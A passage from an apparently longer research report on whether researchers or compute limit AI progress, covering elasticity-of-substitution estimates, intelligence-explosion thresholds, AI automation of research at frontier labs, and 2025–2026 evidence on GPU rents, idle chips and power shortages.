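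## Weighing researchers against computing in the pace of AI progress

A finished data center campus leads to better AI only if researchers find good uses for it. A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually tries it on small models, repeats promising trials on larger ones, and adds the method to a full training run if the gains persist. Each trial uses compute and the researcher's time.

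Careful researchers can save compute by discarding weak ideas before testing them and by learning to predict the results of large runs from small ones. But some methods that help small models don't help large ones, and the only way to find out is to run a large trial. How easily labour can replace compute therefore affects whether a developer should spend more on researchers or on compute, and whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips.

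### How researchers and compute combine

Economists often describe a pair of inputs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for AI research:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- F is the research effort that results.
- K is experimental compute.
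- L is research labour, from people or from AI systems that can do their work.
- γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a developer that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%.
- ρ is σ in a more convenient form.

The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

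Another equation turns effort into better algorithms:

dA/dt = θA^φF^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and θ is a scaling constant. The exponent φ shows whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for the effort wasted when many people work on the same problem at once.

Suppose a developer starts with one unit of compute and one of labour, with equal weights (γ = 0.5). It then raises labour tenfold while compute stays the same:

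σ = 0.5: F = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) = 1.82

σ = 1: F = √10 = 3.16

σ = 2: F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² = 4.33

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | After the tenfold rise, 1% more compute adds | After the tenfold rise, 1% more labour adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 0.91% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30 | 0.24% | 0.76% |

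If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, ten times the labour raises research effort by only 82%, and no amount of labour can more than double it, because compute becomes the main limit. At an elasticity of 2, effort keeps rising as labour is added. Progress speeds up less than effort does if λ, the exponent on research effort, is below 1. With an assumed λ of 0.6, the tenfold rise in labour makes algorithms improve 1.4, 2.0 or 2.4 times as fast at elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2 respectively.

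The ceiling depends heavily on how far σ is below 1. Epoch AI has warned that inputs are often complements in other industries and that AI research may well be similar. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson responds to this warning and calculates that with ρ at −0.2 (σ of about 0.83), unlimited labour would still speed up software progress about 30-fold, close to the 32-fold given by the formula above. Compute and labour could therefore be complements and still allow a very large acceleration before compute limited it.

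The elasticity matters most once AI systems can do the research themselves. If one such system needs c units of inference compute, a developer with H human researchers has this much labour:

L = H + A × (inference compute) ÷ c

Better algorithms let the developer run more copies, which then find better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu ask when this loop would produce an "intelligence explosion", meaning explosive growth in A with no new chips. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experimental compute caps F, so an explosion requires φ above 1. But if φ were above 1, a constant human staff could already have produced an explosion, which they find implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, or equivalently λ ÷ (1 − φ) > 1 when φ is below 1. They consider this possible.

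### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company-year, they collected headcount, average pay, the rental price of computing and an estimate of research compute. They then applied the definition of σ directly, measuring how much the ratio of compute to staff rose when pay rose relative to the price of compute. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes.

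An alternative version of the model replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models. If research compute grows tenfold but training also takes ten times as much, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. The estimated elasticity in this version was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments and labour strict complements.

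The answers differ because the price of compute and the price of an experiment moved in opposite directions relative to pay. For example, if the price of an operation halves, a frontier model comes to need four times as many operations, and pay rises 20%, then compute becomes 58% cheaper relative to pay, but a frontier-sized experiment becomes 67% more expensive. The companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. This implies that they treated compute as a substitute for researchers if the relevant price is that of an operation, but as something they couldn't replace if it is that of a frontier-sized experiment.

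Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions, but they point out that controlling for the size of training runs changed the estimate completely, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. That test is weaker than it looks because they had no yearly data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so the estimate depends only on whether companies had fewer staff when pay was high relative to compute prices.

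The ratio of one third is doubtful too. Denain and Wu's figures, given earlier, imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute in 2024 as on its final training runs. This error is harmless if the ratio stayed the same for ten years, because it affects only the constant term, but both estimates could be wrong if the ratio changed.

The high estimate is also less stable than the low one. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only the years since 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They call the results of these checks qualitatively similar, but that description doesn't fit 0.89 well, because a value below 1 indicates complements. The experiments version stayed near or below zero in every check. Four companies are too few to settle the matter, but the evidence seems to lean slightly towards complements.

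### Experiments and the researchers' own view

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the data and assumptions on every side are weaker than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. Their own estimates of λ ÷ (1 − φ) are an example. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central values of 1.2 to 1.9 from their work for three subfields of AI, all above the threshold of 1. A forecast discussed below takes from them a value of about 0.95 for OpenAI, in a model that counts compute as well as labour.

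*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company could estimate how much researchers and compute each contribute to AI progress. It could give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

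Judging by the production function, doubling labour is too small a change to distinguish between values of σ. It raises effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, 41% if it is 1 and 46% if it is 2. Few managers could tell these increases apart, and a randomised trial would need many teams to do so. A tenfold increase in labour raises effort by 82%, 216% and 333% respectively, which are easy to tell apart, and a company can supply ten times the AI labour far more easily than ten times the staff.

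Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible limit on automated research in 11 interviews, and data in 5. One scientist at a frontier company called human time "a very key constraint on progress" and expected AI to remove it. Some of those who named compute saw it as an engineering problem that more building would solve, while others thought physical limits could prevent explosive growth. The counts measure how often researchers raised each limit, but not how much progress another thousand chips would produce. The sample wasn't random, and the interviews took place before the rapid automation of 2026.

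### What pay and hiring reveal

Developers are paying a lot for good researchers, as we would expect if they are scarce. During Meta's recruiting drive in 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The example campus has 850,000 H100-equivalents and an estimated cost of $30 billion. At that price, $100 million buys about 2,800 H100-equivalents, including their share of the building and power equipment, which is under 0.3% of the computing of a developer with a million. An offer of this size therefore makes sense if one person's judgement gets 0.3% more out of all the company's computing.

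Enormous pay offers show that a few people direct a great deal of computing, but not whether researchers and compute are complements in the strict sense. In the production function above, ten times the compute with the same staff raises the value of an extra researcher 3.3-fold if σ is 0.5, 3.2-fold if it is 1 and 2.1-fold if it is 2, so pay should rise in all three cases.

They are weaker evidence about the supply of researchers in general. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Companies could hardly have hired that fast if capable applicants had run out, although the count includes sales and operations staff. The scarcest people are probably those who have already run experiments at frontier scale. Others can gain that experience only where there is enough compute, so a shortage of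 compute may also slow the training of researchers. Hiring a star researcher from a rival helps the company but doesn't increase the number of researchers in the field.

Visas limit the supply of researchers in a way that money can't fully overcome. Congress caps H-1B visas for new hires at US companies at 85,000 a year, and the government allocates them by lottery when applications exceed the cap. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on many new petitions, initially for a year. The charge is about the price of three H100-equivalents with their share of the data center campus. A frontier developer would pay it readily but still face the lottery, while a university or small start-up might not pay it. Established researchers can often use the O-1 visa for extraordinary ability, which has no cap, so the rules probably restrict junior hiring more than the hiring of well-known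 researchers.

### Whether AI is removing the labour limit

AI could ease a shortage of researchers much faster than universities or visa reforms could. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) cites a securities filing showing that daily code contributed per engineer had reached more than 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter, and that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's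 own models, so it needs an outside check.

Writing code is only part of research. If coding took 60% of a team's time and AI made it instant, the team would work only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% of the work would remain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the same idea, modelling research as a set of complementary tasks, a share of which only humans can do. In the model, better technology shrinks that share. The model leaves out shortages of experimental and training compute, so it covers only the labour side.

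AI progress has sped up much less than coding has. The research organisation METR recently estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimate was much higher than they had expected. They now think that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

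AI already makes some research decisions better than people do. By Anthropic's assessment, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But in a July 2026 test, METR found that AI agents were weaker at longer searches for improvements. It gave them growing budgets to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human experts cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, then stopped gaining much once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People's returns diminished more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, but it suggests that AI had so far relieved the shortage of labour for easy improvements more than for hard ones.

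AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues thought that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries, which would make switching from human researchers to AI very attractive. But the AI systems also compete with the experiments they propose for the same accelerators, so using them replaces part of the shortage of people with a greater need for compute.

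### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution to research is strong enough to keep progress accelerating with no growth in human staff or compute. They multiply three quantities:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both are taken to have roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and its response to algorithms is put at 6.5. For the product of these two numbers and the response of research productivity to capability to exceed 1, that last response must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has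 to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

The estimate of the actual gain starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In Anthropic's survey for the Mythos Preview release, staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). A gain of 15% per point would have required staff to become more than nine times as productive.

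Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. It also describes people's work rather than the whole research effort. If it were equivalent to quadrupling labour without adding compute, the production function with equal weights on labour and compute would give 1.6 to 2.25 times the research effort, for elasticities of substitution between 0.5 and 2. That is 3% to 5% per point.

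The threshold is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, as Cunningham and colleagues cite it, estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when improvements in everything from training data to fine-tuning are included. Assuming tenfold instead of threefold growth raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then exceed the threshold, but the 3% to 5% estimate would not. Both estimates are averages since early 2025, and the gain per point seems to be rising, so they are weak evidence about the latest models. The loop had probably not become self-sustaining by mid-2026, but the margin may have been small.

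### How far a compute shortage delays progress

A shortage of compute slows AI progress by limiting both the size of training runs and the experiments that produce better algorithms. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated the combined effect on METR's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks that an AI agent completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

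In the model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and experimental compute determines how fast efficiency grows. If training and experimental compute grow together, the horizon's growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth also halves the horizon's growth. The delay is longer for more distant milestones. If compute growth halves at the start of 2028, a capability expected at the start of 2029 arrives a year late, and one expected at the start of 2031 arrives three years late.

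They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI agents would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay for 80% reliability would be seven years.

To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which uses the same methods throughout. Ten times the training compute was associated with a horizon about 2.8 times as long, fairly consistently over four orders of magnitude. There was some sign that the gains shrink at the largest sizes. Allowing for that lengthened the delays, from two years to seven for one-week tasks.

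The model's main weakness is its assumption that labour doesn't limit algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers changed the result only slightly, and halving compute growth then cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. But that version has staff numbers growing steadily and doesn't include a sudden supply of AI researchers. If METR is right that AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress considerably, the forecast's calendar dates are outdated. The proportional slowdown is still a useful estimate if compute and labour are strong complements, but if they are substitutes, AI labour could make up for some of the missing chips.

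Algorithmic progress may depend on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2025 work by Gundlach and others that found pretraining efficiency improving 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Over three years, those rates compound to about 16-fold and 3.4-fold. In the extreme case, a better algorithm brings no benefit until the developer has enough compute to use it, so a company with a fixed number of chips would eventually stop benefiting from new methods. A more hopeful possibility is that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected ever more compute, in which case a lasting shortage would give them a reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

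In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each year computing per dollar improves about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. Multiplying the three gives the annual growth in effective compute.

| Case | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trends continue | 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.3 | 1.9 years |
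| Spending stops growing, algorithms improve as before | 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 3.1 years |
| Spending stops growing, algorithms improve at the small-scale rate | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.3 | 5.7 years |

The last row is only a rough guide because it combines a figure for pretraining with figures for AI as a whole. Still, the freeze in spending adds just over one year if algorithms are unaffected and nearly four years if they depend on scale.

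Short interruptions have much smaller effects. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the delay itself (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Both can be right, since a delay can make one company fall behind its competitors while barely slowing the field as a whole.

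Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to study a rule that developers wait before using each new frontier model for their own research. A 14-day wait postponed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Both delays are more than twice the wait because the rule applies again to every new model. The delays are limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

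A small estimate for Anthropic's delay supports Lifland's case for a far longer slowdown, and it comes from a model with many uncertain inputs. The delay was also much milder than a real chip shortage, because Anthropic postponed one large training run but kept its accelerators and continued smaller experiments. A developer that lost its experimental compute for six weeks would fall behind by much more than three days, because its researchers, human or AI, would have nothing to test their ideas on.

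## Finding out which constraint binds now

A developer notices immediately when it runs short of compute, but it can't tell the cause from the shortage alone. The missing chips may not exist yet, or they may be in a warehouse because a substation isn't ready. Much of the published evidence also comes from companies that sell one of the inputs, so a planner needs signs that are harder to exaggerate.

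### Four questions

| Question | What a clear answer shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which input sits idle? | It isn't the limit at that site on that date | Installation time, hoarding and technical faults also leave equipment idle |
| Which price is rising? | Buyers want more of whatever the price covers | One price may cover several inputs, or the seller may hold it down |
| Where do buyers queue, or sellers ration? | Demand exceeds supply at the current price | Buyers apply twice or reserve more than they need |
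| What happened when one input became easier to get? | If output rose at once, that input was the limit | Other inputs may have changed at the same time |

Idle equipment is weak evidence on its own, because every developer has some waiting for installation. If installation takes three months, as it did at CoreWeave in early 2025, a company receiving $3 billion of servers a month will always have about $9 billion of servers that aren't working yet. Chips can also become available for technical reasons. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres. It rented the site, which had power, to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Idle power is just as ambiguous. ERCOT's June 2026 figures show that large users in Texas had approval for 8.9 GW but drew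 only about 4 GW at their peaks. Some may have lacked chips, while others were probably still filling their buildings.

GPU rents are the most quoted prices, but a rent covers the chip, power, building and staff together, so a high rent shows that running capacity is scarce without showing which input is short. In the cost model for the example campus, each chip costs about $18,000 a year to own and run, or $2.10 an hour. If customers rent it 70% of the time, it has to earn $3 per rented hour to break even. *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* (龙玥, 2026) reports that the B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, rented for $6.01 an hour in mid-October 2026 on an index from the data company Silicon Data. Renters were paying about twice the break-even price for a chip that was already running.

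Reported rents for the same chip also vary widely by source. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares $2.74, from actual deals at specialist AI cloud companies, with a median advertised price of $3.53. For the B200, the data company Ornn reported a price of $9.07 in late November. Combining Ornn's figure with Silicon Data's would show a 51% rise in five weeks, but the change of index could account for all of it. Some sellers also keep prices below what buyers would pay. TSMC does this with wafers, so its shortage shows up more in how it divides its output among customers than in its prices.

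Queues and sold-out products reveal such shortages, but they overstate demand when applying costs little, as in the Texas grid queue. Reservations for computing can also overstate demand, because a cloud company can be sold out while some of the chips its customers rent stand idle. Brokers told the technology publication The Information that some AI start-ups had rented more servers than they needed and were quietly looking for other users (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*).

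The method closest to the definition of a binding constraint is to watch what happens when an input becomes easier to get. This method works best for a whole market, because a single developer can also grow by renting chips that are already running, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

### From too few GPUs to chips without power

In 2023, chips appeared to be the binding constraint. Packaging was the scarcest manufacturing step, and even the cloud companies' own divisions ran short. Data Center Dynamics' *Amazon's retail business resolves internal GPU capacity shortage* reports that, according to internal documents, Amazon's retail arm couldn't get enough servers with Nvidia's H100s. In December 2024 the retail arm still expected only a slight improvement by early 2025. An Amazon spokesperson later called those estimates outdated and said the company had ample capacity.

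Developers quickly used the extra chips they got, which is the best evidence that buildings and power were not the general limit. Sales of AI computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and OpenAI's running capacity tripled in 2024, from 0.2 to 0.6 GW. With too few buildings or too little power, many of those chips would have piled up unused.

Other limits were already appearing. Fortune's *Amazon’s datacenter buildout is pushing limits* (2024) described an internal Amazon document that listed power, zoning and permits, water, and labour as problems across the Americas. The list shows that expansion was getting harder, but not which constraint was binding, because a company can have all four problems while only one delays its next building.

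Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was more specific at the end of October 2025, when he said on the BG2 podcast that a company could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He called this his problem "today", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*. He lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with the power and cooling that servers need. His remark was therefore also about finishing construction near a source of power, which the headlines about electricity left out.

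Gerstner noted in the same interview that Microsoft and Google had both just said their cloud businesses would have grown faster with more GPUs. That fits Nadella's account, because customers wanted GPUs that were running, and Microsoft could own chips and still have too few of them running. Nadella had little reason to lie about having idle chips, since they suggest poor planning. But he also had investors to reassure, and a shortage of buildings is a better excuse for slow growth than a shortage of customers. He gave no number, so we can't tell from his remark how much computing Microsoft was missing.

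In 2026, Amazon was keeping some Nvidia GB300 racks in warehouses because the sites meant for them didn't have enough power, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), which draws on internal emails obtained by Business Insider. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of the racks in August and roughly $3 billion a month after that. One team complained that it had no clear forecast for installing them. An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice".

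At Bernstein's assumed $5.9 million per rack, $3 billion buys about 510 racks, or 37,000 chips, which need roughly 110 MW of site power. That is small for Amazon, which has 13.9 GW of data centres in operation and another 44 GW in development, according to figures from the research firm Cleanview cited by 龙玥. Amazon seems to be short of power at particular sites by particular dates, rather than everywhere. Labour is part of the cause. Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs Amazon's AI infrastructure, told staff that the company was paying for workers' housing in West Texas because pipefitters and electricians were so scarce.

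Nvidia's chips may still be scarce even though the warehouses are full. Amazon used to pay for racks when it installed them, but now takes ownership earlier so that competitors can't get them first. At the 24% annual capital cost used for the campus, holding $3 billion of racks costs about $60 million a month. Amazon probably wouldn't pay that if it could order more whenever a building was ready. The stored chips have no value to Amazon this month, but it expects to need them later and fears it won't be able to buy them then.

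### The inference shortage of 2026

GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which thought the most likely cause was growth at OpenAI and Anthropic. Silicon Data's B200 index rose from $4.29 an hour in January to a record $6.11 in March, and was still near that record in October. Nebius, which rents out chips, raised its on-demand prices for four Nvidia models by 17% to 21% from 1 October (Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). Even the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, still rented for a respectable price. Old chips normally lose value as better ones arrive, so this suggests customers wanted any chip that was already running.

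Rationing was widespread too. Anthropic cut its users' quotas at peak hours and rewarded those who worked at other times. This suggests a shortage of capacity for inference in particular, since training doesn't follow the working day. Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs*, found a shortage inside Nvidia, which designs the chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted in July that the company's cloud business, AWS, would be unable to meet demand in 2026 or 2027 (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). By October he described 2027 as "largely sold out" and a good part of 2028 as taken, according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*.

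Jassy was talking about large blocks of capacity, and AWS keeps some capacity for customers who rent by the hour. But InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that engineers had trouble getting even ordinary servers on demand, at AWS and elsewhere. A lack of powered buildings could explain why ordinary servers were scarce as well as GPUs, but the ordinary processors used by AI agents were also in short supply.

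In May 2026, Epoch AI tried to measure the gap between supply and demand directly. It took the 3.4 million GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and assumed they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model from China, at no less than 35 tokens a second for each user. To estimate output, it scaled up its model of a single rack, described earlier, after correcting it with 111 real test runs. The tests implied that chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. Estimated world output was 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for very long ones.

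For demand, Epoch AI started with software engineers. About 47% of the world's 30 million engineers used AI daily. If they all used it as heavily as Meta's staff or as Apple's rules allowed, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. If demand keeps growing tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, the time until demand overtakes supply is:

years = ln(supply ÷ demand) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4)

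| Length of request (input tokens) | Supply (tokens a second) | Years until shortage, low demand | Years until shortage, high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 0.8 | Already short |

Growth rates alone can't show when a shortage begins. The starting levels of supply and demand matter more, and estimates of them differ 40-fold for supply and 20-fold for demand. Capacity runs short first for long requests, which is consistent with the pressure on companies selling coding agents, since agents read a lot of text for every answer.

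A more serious problem with the tenfold figure is that it comes from counts of tokens that Google and other providers processed, which their capacity limited. If the number served grew tenfold while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, providers must have moved to cheaper models, improved their software or used chips that had been idle or doing other work. The count could understate demand, because it leaves out requests that providers turned away. The capacity estimate omits 60% of the world's computing power and treats every chip it includes as available for inference. Apple's figure is a spending limit, so it probably overstates what engineers use. Rents and quotas are better evidence of a shortage in 2026.

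Newer figures suggest that supply has grown faster than the estimate assumed. Epoch AI's measure of the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Nvidia's finance chief said in November that the cost of a token had fallen by nearly 60% since May, according to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), an automatically generated brief. That drop doesn't show that the shortage is over, because token costs can fall while chip prices rise if each chip produces many more tokens.

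### What changed in November

In late November the research firm SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut rents on small Blackwell clusters by up to about 35%, and that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of Nvidia's older H200s (自由時報, *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200*, 2026). *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a copy of a 财联社 news report, gives a fuller account. Small customers had been paying $15 to $15.50 an hour and now paid $10 to $12, about the same as large customers. SpaceX offered the H200s for early 2027 at about $5, 23% below the market price.

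Ornn's indices also fell, with the B200 down 9% from its November peak, the H200 down 16%, and the newer B300 down 24% from mid-October. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. If Silicon Data's B200 index also fell 9% from its October level, it would still be about 28% above its January low.

This pattern may have arisen because new data centres opened, demand weakened, or renters gave up older chips before better ones arrived. Parekh (2026) suggests in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that US restrictions on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia may also be freeing computing capacity for others.

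Cluster size seems to matter too. Elon Musk replied that prices were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer, while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive and SpaceX's average price was rising (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). He has an interest in saying so because he has chips to rent out, but his account is plausible because a developer can't assemble one large training cluster from scattered small ones. In the last week of November, rental prices rose for the B200, H100 and H200 but fell for the B300 (EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026)). The shortage had probably eased for small clusters and some older chips, but a few weeks of prices can't show whether it was ending for everyone.

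### Comparing statements with behaviour

Companies tend to name the limit that suits them. TSMC's managers said in January that its wafers were the bottleneck, which supports TSMC's prices. Nvidia can blame power for delays without admitting any weakness in demand for its chips. Cloud companies blame local opposition when they want governments to overrule it. In October the head of AWS complained of about 100 proposed local bans and $68 billion of blocked data centres (Uko, 2026, *Amazon warns $68 billion in blocked data centers threatens US AI lead*). At the example campus's costs, $68 billion is about 2 GW of capacity if the figure includes the servers and 8 GW if it covers only the buildings.

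A company's spending is harder to fake than its claims about what limits it. Nvidia agreed to pay $2 billion for about 20% of Lancium, a power developer, to secure several gigawatts for its customers, according to The Information's *AWS Tells Engineers to Cut CPU Waste Amid Crunch*. A chip designer would have little reason to buy into a power developer if its customers already had enough power to run every chip it sold. Amazon has pledged $1 billion to communities near its data centres, which suggests that opposition to them causes significant delays. TSMC claimed that wafers were the main limit, but its inspections of customers' power supplies suggest that power was also a concern.

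Internal documents deserve more weight than public statements because people write them to get work done. Their forecasts can still be wrong. Kalyanaraman said he had promised Jassy in 2023 that AWS would be out of its capacity shortage by 2027, but AWS now expects demand to exceed capacity that year too.

### Hyperscalers, renters and small laboratories

Judging by the four questions, Amazon's binding constraint appears to be powered buildings. Racks are idle, the company pays extra to house construction workers, and customers have reserved the capacity years ahead. The fourth question has no clear answer yet, but if a delayed site gets power and Amazon fills it within weeks, power was the limit there. Other hyperscalers may differ. Google was struggling to get enough of TSMC's output in March, according to Dylan Patel, so it may have had room for more chips than it could get.

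A frontier developer that rents computing doesn't need to know which input its supplier lacks, because it buys them all together. Through most of 2026, Anthropic was limited by the supply of large blocks of computing that were already running. It paid $1.25 billion a month for about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or $5.70 an hour for each. The true rate was lower, because the deal also covered part of Colossus 2, but Anthropic probably still paid well above the ordinary H100 rent. Its refusal to renew the H200s shows that it no longer wanted every chip at any price. But those H200s are less than 5% of the computing that Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had at the end of 2025, so the refusal is weak evidence about its need for newer chips.

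A small laboratory usually runs out of money before the market runs out of chips. A thousand Blackwell chips cost about $134 million a year at SpaceX's old rate for small clusters, and $96 million at the middle of the new range. That saving matters more to a laboratory with a fixed budget than to Anthropic, and the laboratory can use the small clusters that became cheaper in November. But it can't reserve capacity years ahead, so it is the first to go without when on-demand chips run out.

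### China, the Gulf states and Europe

China has plenty of power for AI. It added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024 alone, much of it solar and wind, which is over ten times what all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need. Its shortage of advanced chips is largely the result of US export controls, which began in October 2022. Since 2023 the main threshold has been a score:

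score = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

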